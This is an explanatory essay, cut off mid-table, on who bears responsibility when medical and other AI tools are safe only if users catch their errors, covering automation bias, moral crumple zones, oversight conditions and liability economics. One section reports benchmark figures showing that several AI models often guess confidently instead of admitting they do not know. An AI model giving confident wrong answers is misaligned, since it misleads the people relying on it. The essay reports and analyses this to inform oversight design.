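# Who is responsible when an AI system is safe only if its users catch its errors

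## What it means for safety to depend on the user

Many AI tools make mistakes that their users have to catch. A doctor reviews a program's recommendation before acting on it, a lawyer looks up the cases cited in a machine-drafted brief, a driver watches the road while the car steers, and chatbot users see a reminder to check important information. Makers and regulators often consider such tools safe because a person is there to catch the mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether that person prevents much harm or mainly is held responsible for it.

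*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a routine case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds a nodule, a small lump that she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps further procedures. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer treatment is delayed and she may be liable. She may have to answer for either choice, although she didn't build the tool and probably didn't choose it.

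How much weight she should give the warning depends on how good the tool is, and thyroid tools are uneven. *The current landscape of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, a review from a surgeon's perspective, describes a small study in which eight medical students and twelve trainee doctors used one such program, S-Detect. Benign conditions such as cysts were diagnosed correctly in every case, but papillary carcinoma, a thyroid cancer, was diagnosed correctly in only 15%. With the program's help, the share of correct biopsy decisions remained at 69%, and experienced users did no better than students. There is still good reason to want such a tool, because doctors send many patients for biopsies that prove unnecessary. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public describes a study of whether a program could safely reduce the number of biopsies, involving over 4,500 adults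 whose doctors had recommended one.

### Four designs

The thyroid tool has a user-dependent design, meaning that an error by the system does harm unless the user notices it. The term describes where the protection lies, not how good the tool is. Other safeguards may come earlier. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI (2026)* divides the work of ensuring that medical AI is safe among central bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the hospital that adopts the tool, and the individual provider, and finds that a large amount falls to the provider.

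Case-by-case professional review makes checking somebody's job. A person must review or approve each output before it takes effect, which is the usual meaning of "human in the loop", and the organisation gives that person time and authority to do so. *Balancing Innovation and Control* suggests a version in which vetted fellow clinicians verify AI-generated responses, possibly for pay or education credits. In the thyroid case, a second specialist would look at the flagged scan before anyone mentioned a biopsy. This kind of review can be hard to distinguish from user-dependent design, because a hospital can call the endocrinologist herself the human in the loop and give her no extra resources for the job. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, think this is common and that such review often turns into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals" under time pressure.

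Oversight by monitoring and audit does not require inspecting every output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines continuous monitoring as the ongoing, automated observation, analysis and control of AI systems in use, and audits as formal reviews of a system's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance with its own rules and outside standards. A hospital working this way would log every flag the thyroid tool raised, compare the flags with later biopsy results, and withdraw the tool if false alarms increased. This can reveal a pattern that no single doctor sees enough patients to notice. But unless a monitoring alarm stops the output first, the hospital learns about an error only after it has affected a patient.

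In the remaining design, nobody reviews the output and the maker is responsible for it. The thyroid program would issue its own report, and the company would be responsible for any cancers the program missed. The case for this design has become harder to dismiss. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to those same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Where that holds, adding a reviewer makes the result worse. The article concedes that these tasks are closer to licensing exams than to work in a clinic. Patients also may not accept the arrangement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for the endoscopist to oversee the AI.

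Hospitals can and probably should combine these designs. Bengio and colleagues describe the general idea, known as defence-in-depth, in which independent layers of protection overlap so that when one fails, another may still hold. But a tool's safety still depends on the user for every kind of error that only the user can stop.

### Role responsibility, blame and liability

"The doctor is responsible" can mean at least three things. Role responsibility is having the task of preventing or catching an error, whether or not one can. Blame is the moral judgment that a person did wrong in letting harm happen. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm or otherwise answer for it.

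Suppose a hospital has a second specialist read every scan that its thyroid tool flags. To save money, it drops the second reading and adds a box to the software that the endocrinologist ticks to confirm she has reviewed the AI result. She alone must now catch the tool's errors, but legal liability may not have changed. In many legal systems, the hospital is still liable for its employees' negligence, and the company that sold the tool is still liable for a defective product. Ticking the box also doesn't settle whether the endocrinologist is to blame for an error she misses. If the tool misses a tumour that left no visible sign on the image, she did nothing wrong by missing it too.

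Liability can also shift without any change in the doctor's work, such as when the company signs a contract promising to cover the hospital's losses from the tool's errors.

In practice the three tend to fall on the same person, most likely the one nearest the patient. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, liability could fall on the physician as final decision maker, on the organisation if it deployed an unsafe tool or failed to train its staff, or on the developer if the system is flawed. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) worry that physicians will bear most of it, including liability for errors over which they have limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*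 favours dividing the role among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Developers would define what the tool is for, document its limits and validate updates. Hospitals would test it locally, train staff and monitor incidents, and clinicians would interpret the output for the patient in front of them. The reason for the split is that an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data, alter an update or detect alone that the tool's accuracy has drifted as patients change.

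### What "merely shifting" responsibility would mean

Critics often say that user-dependent designs merely shift responsibility onto the user. This charge is worth testing only if it claims both that the user gains the duty to catch errors without the means to do so and that total harm does not fall.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that lists what reviewers need. They have to understand the system, have time to weigh its output, be entitled to contest its advice, and be able in practice to step in. The endocrinologist would need to know, for instance, that her program does well on cysts and badly on one kind of cancer. She would also need a few minutes for a second look, and the freedom to overrule the program without a penalty that makes agreeing easier.

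The main measure of harm is residual error, the errors left after the user's review. It equals the system's error rate times one minus the detection rate, the share of errors that the user catches. If a tool errs in 10% of cases and users catch 80% of those errors, errors remain in 2% of cases. Needless biopsies after false alarms also count as harm. Unaided doctors miss cancers too, so the harm should be compared with what would happen otherwise, whether that is a doctor working unaided or the same tool in a different design.

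The charge would be weaker if users working at their normal pace caught a high proportion of errors, if total harm fell after a tool was introduced, or if users routinely caught errors that nobody else could have caught. The last is plausible in medicine, where the doctor, unlike the developer, has met the patient.

Either part can be true without the other, and then "merely shifting" is the wrong complaint. A tool might be so accurate that harm falls even though users catch almost none of its errors. Patients are better off, but the users' checking contributes almost nothing, and it is hard to see why users should answer for the errors they miss. Or users might have everything they need and harm might still not fall, in which case the more likely problem is a bad tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research literature, describes something close to the full charge: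 without transparency and well-specified ways of working, clinician responsibility can become a default legal position that does not itself prevent predictable failures.

### Automation bias

Much of the dispute depends on the detection rate, and the main reason to expect a low one is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss what the automation fails to flag. Psychologists call these errors of commission and errors of omission. The endocrinologist makes an error of commission if she sends a patient for a biopsy because of the tool's flag, even though it contradicts what she sees herself. She makes an error of omission if the tool marks nothing and she misses a nodule that she would have spotted unaided. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because without a flag she has no particular spot to examine and no advice to disagree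 with.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload. It notes that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce the burden on clinicians, who may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. The time and effort they spend checking whether the output is correct offsets the reduction in their workload. AHRQ also warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. When errors are rare, clinicians may become complacent and miss the few that occur.

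Rare errors are harder to notice, partly because users become less vigilant and partly because they get little practice at catching them. A doctor who reads twenty scans a week with a tool that errs once in 200 scans will encounter an error about every ten weeks, and may not learn for months which scan it was.

Users can also fail to catch errors without any lapse on their part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool is wrong on 2% of scans and the doctor on 5%, that their mistakes are independent, and that each scan has a yes-or-no answer. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and about 72% of the time it is the doctor. If she has nothing else to go on, it is sensible for her to always defer to the tool, but then she catches none of its errors.

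A more accurate tool can make its users worse at catching errors, so whether patients benefit depends on which effect is larger. If a tool errs in 10% of cases and its users catch 80% of the errors, 2% of cases end with an uncaught error. If the error rate drops to 1% and users catch only 30% of errors, that figure falls to 0.7%. If the error rate drops only to 4% and users catch 40%, it rises to 2.4%, and the improved tool has made things slightly worse.

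### How often current models guess

This matters mainly because, as of autumn 2026, AI systems still made errors and did not reliably admit when they did not know, though models differ enormously. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields including law, health, business and software. *Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

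In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

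Users care more about how many of the answers they see are wrong. The firm's net score is in effect right answers minus wrong ones, so its published scores can be used to roughly estimate how many answers were right and how many were wrong for three of the models.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, among full answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 1 in 8 |
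| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | about 1 in 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | about 1 in 14 |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, answers the most questions correctly of the three, but it still guesses more than half the time when it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leaves over a third of the questions without a full answer. This is inconvenient, but a refusal at least shows the user which questions to look up. When a model gives confident wrong answers, the user has to work out which answers need checking.

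These rates can't be applied directly to everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models had already mastered, leaving only hard ones. OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that the company's launch post first gave 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. Part of the gap between these figures and 50% must come from what each measure counts, since leaving correct answers out of the denominator raises the rate. But even at 2%, someone who asks fifty questions a week would get about one wrong answer, and people are bad at noticing errors that rare.

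### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical and economic theory can show when it is fair or efficient to expect users to check an AI system's output, given assumptions about how burdensome checking is and who can do it, but it cannot establish that those assumptions hold. Statutes, contracts and on-screen warnings show who has the task of checking and who pays, at least on paper.

Controlled experiments are the best source on detection rates because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there were. However, participants know that someone is watching and usually meet errors far more often than they would at work. Studies of tools in daily use capture real workloads and habits, but often nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Accident investigations and court rulings reconstruct single failures in detail but provide little evidence of how often users prevented one. In studies of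 blame, participants are given a description of an accident and asked who was at fault, which measures how people assign blame but not whether they assign it fairly.

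## When a person can fairly be expected to catch a machine's errors

### What automation leaves for people to do

Psychologists and engineers worried about this problem long before doctors had AI tools. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the people who watch over automated industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

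People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, although someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

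Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, and she will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency leaves no time for it. The first people to monitor automated plants had learned by running them manually, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

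Bainbridge considers another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the job because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor test of the computer's decisions.

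Not all of these problems apply equally to a doctor with an AI tool. The half-hour limit probably matters least, since the endocrinologist with the thyroid program sees a new patient every few minutes, instead of watching a quiet dial, and would look at the scan anyway. Loss of skill is a bigger concern, especially for doctors who train with the tool from the start and never read hundreds of scans unaided. The problem of being given an impossible task applies fully whenever a hospital buys a tool because it detects things that doctors miss. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a tumour detector that relies on correlations between pixels too subtle for human eyes. A doctor can't verify its output by looking again. She could order a biopsy, but that would defeat the tool's purpose if it was meant to avoid needless biopsies.

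Bainbridge expected automated systems to keep human operators, partly because some tasks cost too much to automate and partly because the public won't accept high-risk systems with no human component. Her remedies include simulator practice, a short period of manual control in every shift, and automatic systems that fail obviously. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the operators can follow, even if this is less efficient. These remedies cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice. Some failures happen within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. If no reliable automatic response to such a failure exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built.

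### Moral crumple zones

Bainbridge's operators fail for predictable reasons, but the public may blame them anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. Elish assumes that designers, managers, regulators and operators all share control over a complex system, but argues that rules and customs leave responsibility with the operator. After an accident, the press and officials concentrate on what the operator did, and people blame her for more than she controlled.

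Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe that helped to start the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times nonetheless blamed the accident primarily on human error.

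Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air soon became so large that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

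Elish also finds this pattern in aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's under these rules.

The premise about shared control is well supported in both cases. The claim that the blame was misplaced is harder to assess, because the operators did make serious mistakes. Elish says so about Three Mile Island, and she accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. The operators seem to have deserved some of the blame, but not all of it.

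Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could detect the fault only through patients' reports of pain, and by the time the story broke, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are apparently more likely to form when an accident is sudden and public and the operator visibly did something wrong. Two accidents chosen as illustrations can't show how often they form. Elish also limits her argument to perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and leaves legal liability aside. She does not oppose automation, and credits it with making flying significantly safer. An operator can therefore be blamed unfairly in a system that has reduced harm overall.

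### What an overseer needs

To say that blame is misplaced, one needs a standard for where it belongs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer one. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default.
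- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack this, as may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests suitable weight.

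According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if and only if she meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control). They sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A lazy overseer who meets all three conditions is therefore responsible but ineffective, while one who lacks any of them is neither responsible nor effective. If this is right, a reviewer who isn't given the means to catch a certain kind of error doesn't protect the organisation against it, and the organisation has no grounds for blaming her when she misses it.

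The account is less clear about carelessness. Sterz and colleagues say that the complacency a reliable system encourages could be interpreted as a lack of self-control or as intentions that no longer fit the role. The choice matters because, by their own formula, a lack of self-control excuses the overseer and bad intentions don't. The sensible test is probably whether an ordinary conscientious person could have stayed alert in the same job. By that test, an overseer can be blamed for skipping a two-minute check to leave early, but not for losing concentration after hours in front of a quiet display.

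People can also be responsible for their own ignorance. A doctor who skips the training session on a new tool may be unable to recognize its errors, but she knew about the session, could have attended and chose not to. If the hospital never offered the session, it can't blame her for that ignorance.

Overseers seem to connect responsibility with power and knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

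The four conditions in the 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues have a more practical purpose. Duke Health summarises them as knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. The last two separate being allowed to overrule a tool from being able to make that decision take effect, which Sterz and colleagues cover together as causal power. Time is also a condition in its own right, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines knowledge and power. Intentions aren't on the medical list, perhaps because van de Sande and colleagues take clinicians' good will for granted. A hospital can supply most of the listed conditions and audit them fairly easily, for example by counting how many minutes its doctors get per scan.

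Neither list defines how much knowledge or time is enough. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, suggest comparing each checking duty with what the person who holds it can do. Ten minutes might be plenty for checking the drug doses in a discharge letter but far too little for working out why a premature baby's treatment changed three weeks earlier. On this view, a heavy duty is fair if the checking is manageable and the reviewer has adequate information, time and authority. An AI error or a complaint about workload does not by itself show that the duty is unfair. The researchers developed the idea from 64 Reddit threads, mainly in nursing and medical communities, and did not observe any hospital using AI for discharge, so it is not an established finding.

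### The thyroid tool, error by error

The thyroid program shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that the endocrinologist has a busy clinic, that she may overrule the tool if she writes a justification, and that the maker has told her the tool's overall accuracy but not how it performs on each type of cancer. The table gives a plausible assessment of three errors the tool might make.

| Condition | It flags a harmless cyst | It clears a nodule that looks suspicious | It clears a cancer with no visible sign |
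|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power; ability to intervene | Yes, she can decline the biopsy | Yes, she can order one | Only by ordering biopsies for everyone |
| Authority | Yes, with paperwork | Yes, with paperwork | Yes, but she has no reason to use it |
| Epistemic access; knowledge | Mostly, since she can see that it is a cyst | Yes, if she examines the scan herself | No |
| Self-control; time | Doubtful in a busy clinic | Doubtful, as no flag prompts a second look | More time would not help |
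| Fitting intentions | Under strain, since agreeing is safer for her | Probably | Probably |
| Fair to expect her to catch it? | Yes, if overruling carries no penalty | Yes, if she has time to look properly | No |

A doctor using an AI tool can fairly be held responsible for some of its errors but not others. A policy that simply makes her responsible for reviewing the tool's output doesn't distinguish between these errors.

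The hospital could fix several of the problems in the table with little effort by asking the maker for accuracy figures by cancer type and requiring the same paperwork for agreeing with the tool as for overruling it. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, even when they should. The hospital presumably introduced the paperwork to make doctors careful, but it would then make them more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

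### The medical case against relying on clinicians

Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the BMJ, argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. The arrangement assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. It appeals to regulators and health bodies, which widely recommend it, because it promises safety while letting hospitals adopt AI faster. They also note that radiology programs usually go through medical device regulation, but many emergency-department risk scores and general-purpose text generators don't. For an unregulated tool, the doctor's review may be the only serious check.

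Hospitals could keep the review and hire more doctors to relieve the shortage of time, but extra staff would not solve a problem that Abulibdeh and colleagues raise. They argue that a single reviewer cannot detect some harms, particularly those that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose the thyroid tool misses twice as many cancers in older women from one ethnic minority. An endocrinologist who sees four such patients a month cannot tell this from bad luck, however carefully she examines each scan.

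They propose treating AI as one input to clinical deliberation, giving community-owned bodies the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The second proposal seems the best fit for the problem they describe, provided that those bodies get data on many patients, because clinical deliberation would still depend on people who see one case at a time.

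W. Nicholson Price II, the University of Michigan law professor who wrote *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, adds that a suitable clinician often isn't available. In an interview with Michigan Law, he describes a tool that could do work that otherwise requires an ophthalmologist. If it is safe only when an ophthalmologist double-checks its answers, it is useless in places without one, which are the places that need it most. He wants hospitals to specify what the human is there to do, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy.

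The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others. It had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. A radiologist looking at a single X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this. For the long term, Price proposes evaluating AI systems as independent tools, with minimal oversight by clinicians, and having experts audit random samples of their output once they are in use.

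Such a test would at least show regulators how much of a tool's safety comes from the tool itself. However, a strict regulator might keep some tools off the market that fail on their own but may still help patients when a good specialist supervises them. Labelling these tools for specialist use only would be better. For a clinic with no specialist, the alternative to an imperfect tool is often no diagnosis, and a tool could be better than that while still being worse than a good doctor.

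### The case for holding professionals responsible

A good reply to all this is that catching errors is a normal part of professional work. Doctors and lawyers accept such duties knowingly, and society gives them authority and usually good pay in return. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot, for example, chose the tool and sets her own pace. She can look up every cited case in a legal database and delete any that don't exist. Since she meets every condition on both lists, and the chatbot's developer doesn't even know the brief exists, it is hard to see who else should be responsible for a fabricated citation.

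The endocrinologist's consent is weaker, because the hospital chose the tool and she may not be free to refuse it. Her position would be closer to the lawyer's if she could switch the tool off.

Professionals also have context that the system lacks. An image-reading program can't take into account that the patient's mother had thyroid cancer unless someone enters the fact. Sterz and colleagues describe the hope that people are better at judging unusual cases, and they cite studies in which operators did identify errors by automated systems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. This is a strong argument for keeping a person involved in decisions, but it gives less reason to expect her to catch errors that context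 doesn't help reveal, such as a misclassified pattern of pixels.

Supporters of the duty can also point out that senior doctors already answer for trainees' work. But a supervisor knows her trainees. She can ask a trainee to explain a diagnosis and hold back harder cases until he is ready. A trainee who can't handle a case will often say so, whereas many AI models guess confidently.

The comparison with instruments works better, though it supports a narrower duty for the user. A doctor relies on a blood analyser without repeating the measurement by hand because the laboratory calibrates the machine and tests it with control samples. She is responsible for ordering the right test and for noticing a result that makes no sense for the patient. If hospitals treated AI tools the same way, clinicians would be responsible for how they use and interpret the output, and someone else would be responsible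 for its accuracy.

Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. But designers and managers are human too, and "human error" in accident reports rarely refers to their mistakes. According to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of the research, a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight, which also depends on things like the reviewer's competence and independence.

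### Why warnings come last

Safety engineers decide how much to ask of users by ranking the ways of controlling a risk. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safe. The next option is a protective measure in the device or its manufacture, such as an alarm or an automatic cut-off. Information for users, with training where appropriate, comes last.

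The order reflects how much each control depends on people behaving well. If an X-ray machine can't physically deliver a dangerous dose, the patient is safe from one whatever anyone does. An automatic cut-off protects the patient even if the user is tired or distracted, as long as it works. A warning label protects the patient only if the user reads it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and can act on it, every time. Bainbridge applied much the same logic when she assigned rare faults to alarms and very fast failures to automatic responses.

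For the thyroid tool, safe design might mean designing it not to classify the kinds of nodule on which it performs badly. A protective measure might be software that automatically sends the scan to a second specialist whenever the doctor and the tool disagree. Information would be a notice that the tool often misses papillary carcinoma. A user-dependent design relies mainly on such information.

Sterz and colleagues describe another way to build the protection into the system. The program produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one member, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this has made the combined decisions of person and program more accurate, and the person has to consider only the cases that the program can't narrow to one answer.

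The ranking allows warnings, and sometimes little else is practical. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't anticipate every question or check every answer. But it can train the model to decline questions it can't answer reliably. Current models differ enormously in how well they do this, which suggests that many developers could do more before leaving users to catch the errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human oversight as one layer of risk management, for risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. It also divides the work among more people. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, while a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and a compliance officer can demand retraining. The paper warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible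 for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

### How a safer tool can make its users look worse

A tool can become safer even as it becomes less fair to hold its users responsible for the errors they miss, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve each of a tool's 1,000 outputs, and each check takes two minutes. At first the tool errs 2% of the time and doctors catch 80% of the errors, so they miss four. The developer then reduces the error rate to 0.5%, but the doctors come to trust the tool more and catch only 40% of the errors, so they miss three.

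| Per 1,000 outputs | Original tool | Improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 20 | 5 |
| Errors that doctors catch | 16 | 2 |
| Errors that remain | 4 | 3 |
| Share of errors that doctors miss | 20% | 60% |
| Checking time per error caught | about 2 hours | about 17 hours |

Patients are slightly better off with the improved tool. Harm would have risen only if the detection rate had fallen below 20%. But the share of errors the doctors miss has tripled, and because a doctor approved every output, the hospital records each remaining error as one that a doctor missed. A manager who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that the staff had become careless.

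If the improved tool were used without review, five errors would reach patients, and all five would be recorded as the tool's. The review prevents two of them. The other three still reach patients but are recorded as the doctors' errors, which shifts responsibility for them from the tool to the doctors.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. Thirty-three hours of a doctor's time is well spent if it prevents two deaths, but not if it prevents two misspelled names. Human oversight can also introduce errors, as Gaube and colleagues note. If the doctors wrongly overrule three of the 995 correct outputs, and those mistakes are as serious as the tool's, the review causes more harm than it prevents. A hospital can tell whether this is happening only if it records the errors doctors catch, the errors they miss, and the correct outputs they overrule.

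## Who should pay: economic models of checking and accuracy

Some errors will get through however carefully a hospital reviews its AI tools, and somebody will have to pay for the harm. Economists are mainly interested in how the rule about who pays affects behaviour beforehand. A developer has a reason to build a more accurate tool if it expects to pay for errors, while making doctors pay gives them a reason to check the tool.

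### The cheapest avoider

The usual economic principle is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law.

Sometimes the developer is clearly the cheapest avoider. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* points out that a developer has to change a design only once to guard against user error, while users have to be careful every time. Suppose 10,000 doctors each read 1,000 scans a year and spend two minutes per scan checking for one recurring fault. These checks take over 330,000 hours a year, so the developer should fix the fault if the fix costs less than those hours are worth.

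In other cases, the user is better placed than the developer to prevent harm. The Cato Institute argues that a securities firm using a general-purpose model can prevent breaches of securities law much more easily than the model's developer can, partly because the firm can have its own compliance team.

The principle gives no simple answer when both sides can take care, as they usually can with AI tools. The developer can remove some errors and the doctor can catch some of the rest, so the cheapest way to reduce harm probably involves both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a party with no liability will invest too little in prevention. But splitting the cost of harm weakens each party's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a precaution costs $60 and prevents $100 of expected harm. A developer that pays for all the harm will take the precaution, but one that pays for half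 won't, because it would spend $60 to save $50.

It also matters whether the threat of paying would change anyone's behaviour. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* therefore looks for the party that can avoid harm at the lowest cost among those that liability can deter. It argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries from AI systems, regardless of fault, partly because consumers misjudge risks and their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky products. For legal and financial AI, it would keep existing duties of care, because advisers who had to insure clients against market losses would be paying for outcomes they can't control.

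### An expert who can check her tool

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the case in which both sides can take care. An expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, as when a surgeon chooses between an established drug and an operation. The drug is worth 0 to the surgeon and the operation is worth V, but if the patient turns out to be unsuitable (the "bad state"), the operation also harms the patient and damages the surgeon's reputation.

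Before choosing, she can consult an AI tool. In the model, the tool's accuracy, p, is the probability that it relies on sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. A tool with an accuracy of 0.8 is therefore right 90% of the time, because half of its hallucinations are correct by chance.

The surgeon can then check the recommendation at a cost. Checking exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. If she finds a hallucination, she ignores the tool's advice and decides using only what she knew before.

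| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Benefit to the expert of the risky option | 1 |
| H | Harm to the patient in the bad state | 4 |
| d | Loss to the expert's reputation in the bad state | 1 |
| q | Probability of the bad state | 0.5 |
| m | Probability that checking exposes a hallucination | 0.8 |
| k | Cost of checking | 0.1 |

With these invented values, a fully liable surgeon wouldn't operate without advice, because she would gain 1 and expect to lose 2.5. Advice against operating doesn't change her decision, so she needs to consider checking the tool's advice only when it recommends the operation.

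Let L be what she personally loses if the operation goes wrong. If she is liable, L = H + d. If the developer is liable, L = d. Let N = qL − V, her expected net loss from operating without any advice. Checking is worthwhile at some level of accuracy only if N is positive and

m/k ≥ qL / (V × N)

In words, checking must be effective enough for its cost. In the example with the surgeon liable, N is 1.5, the left side is 8 and the right side is about 1.67, so the condition holds easily. She then checks as long as accuracy lies between two thresholds:

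lower = [(1 − m)N + k] / [(1 − m)N + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)] = 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 0.31

upper = [mN − k] / [mN − k + 2(1 − q)k] = 1.1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.92

The thresholds come from her expected payoff for each choice after the tool has recommended operating, shown in the next table. With these values, her expected payoff is 2.5p − 1.5 if she operates without checking and 1.3p − 0.4 if she checks first.

| Accuracy | Operate unchecked | Check first | Use the drug | Best choice |
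|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.14 | 0 | Use the drug |
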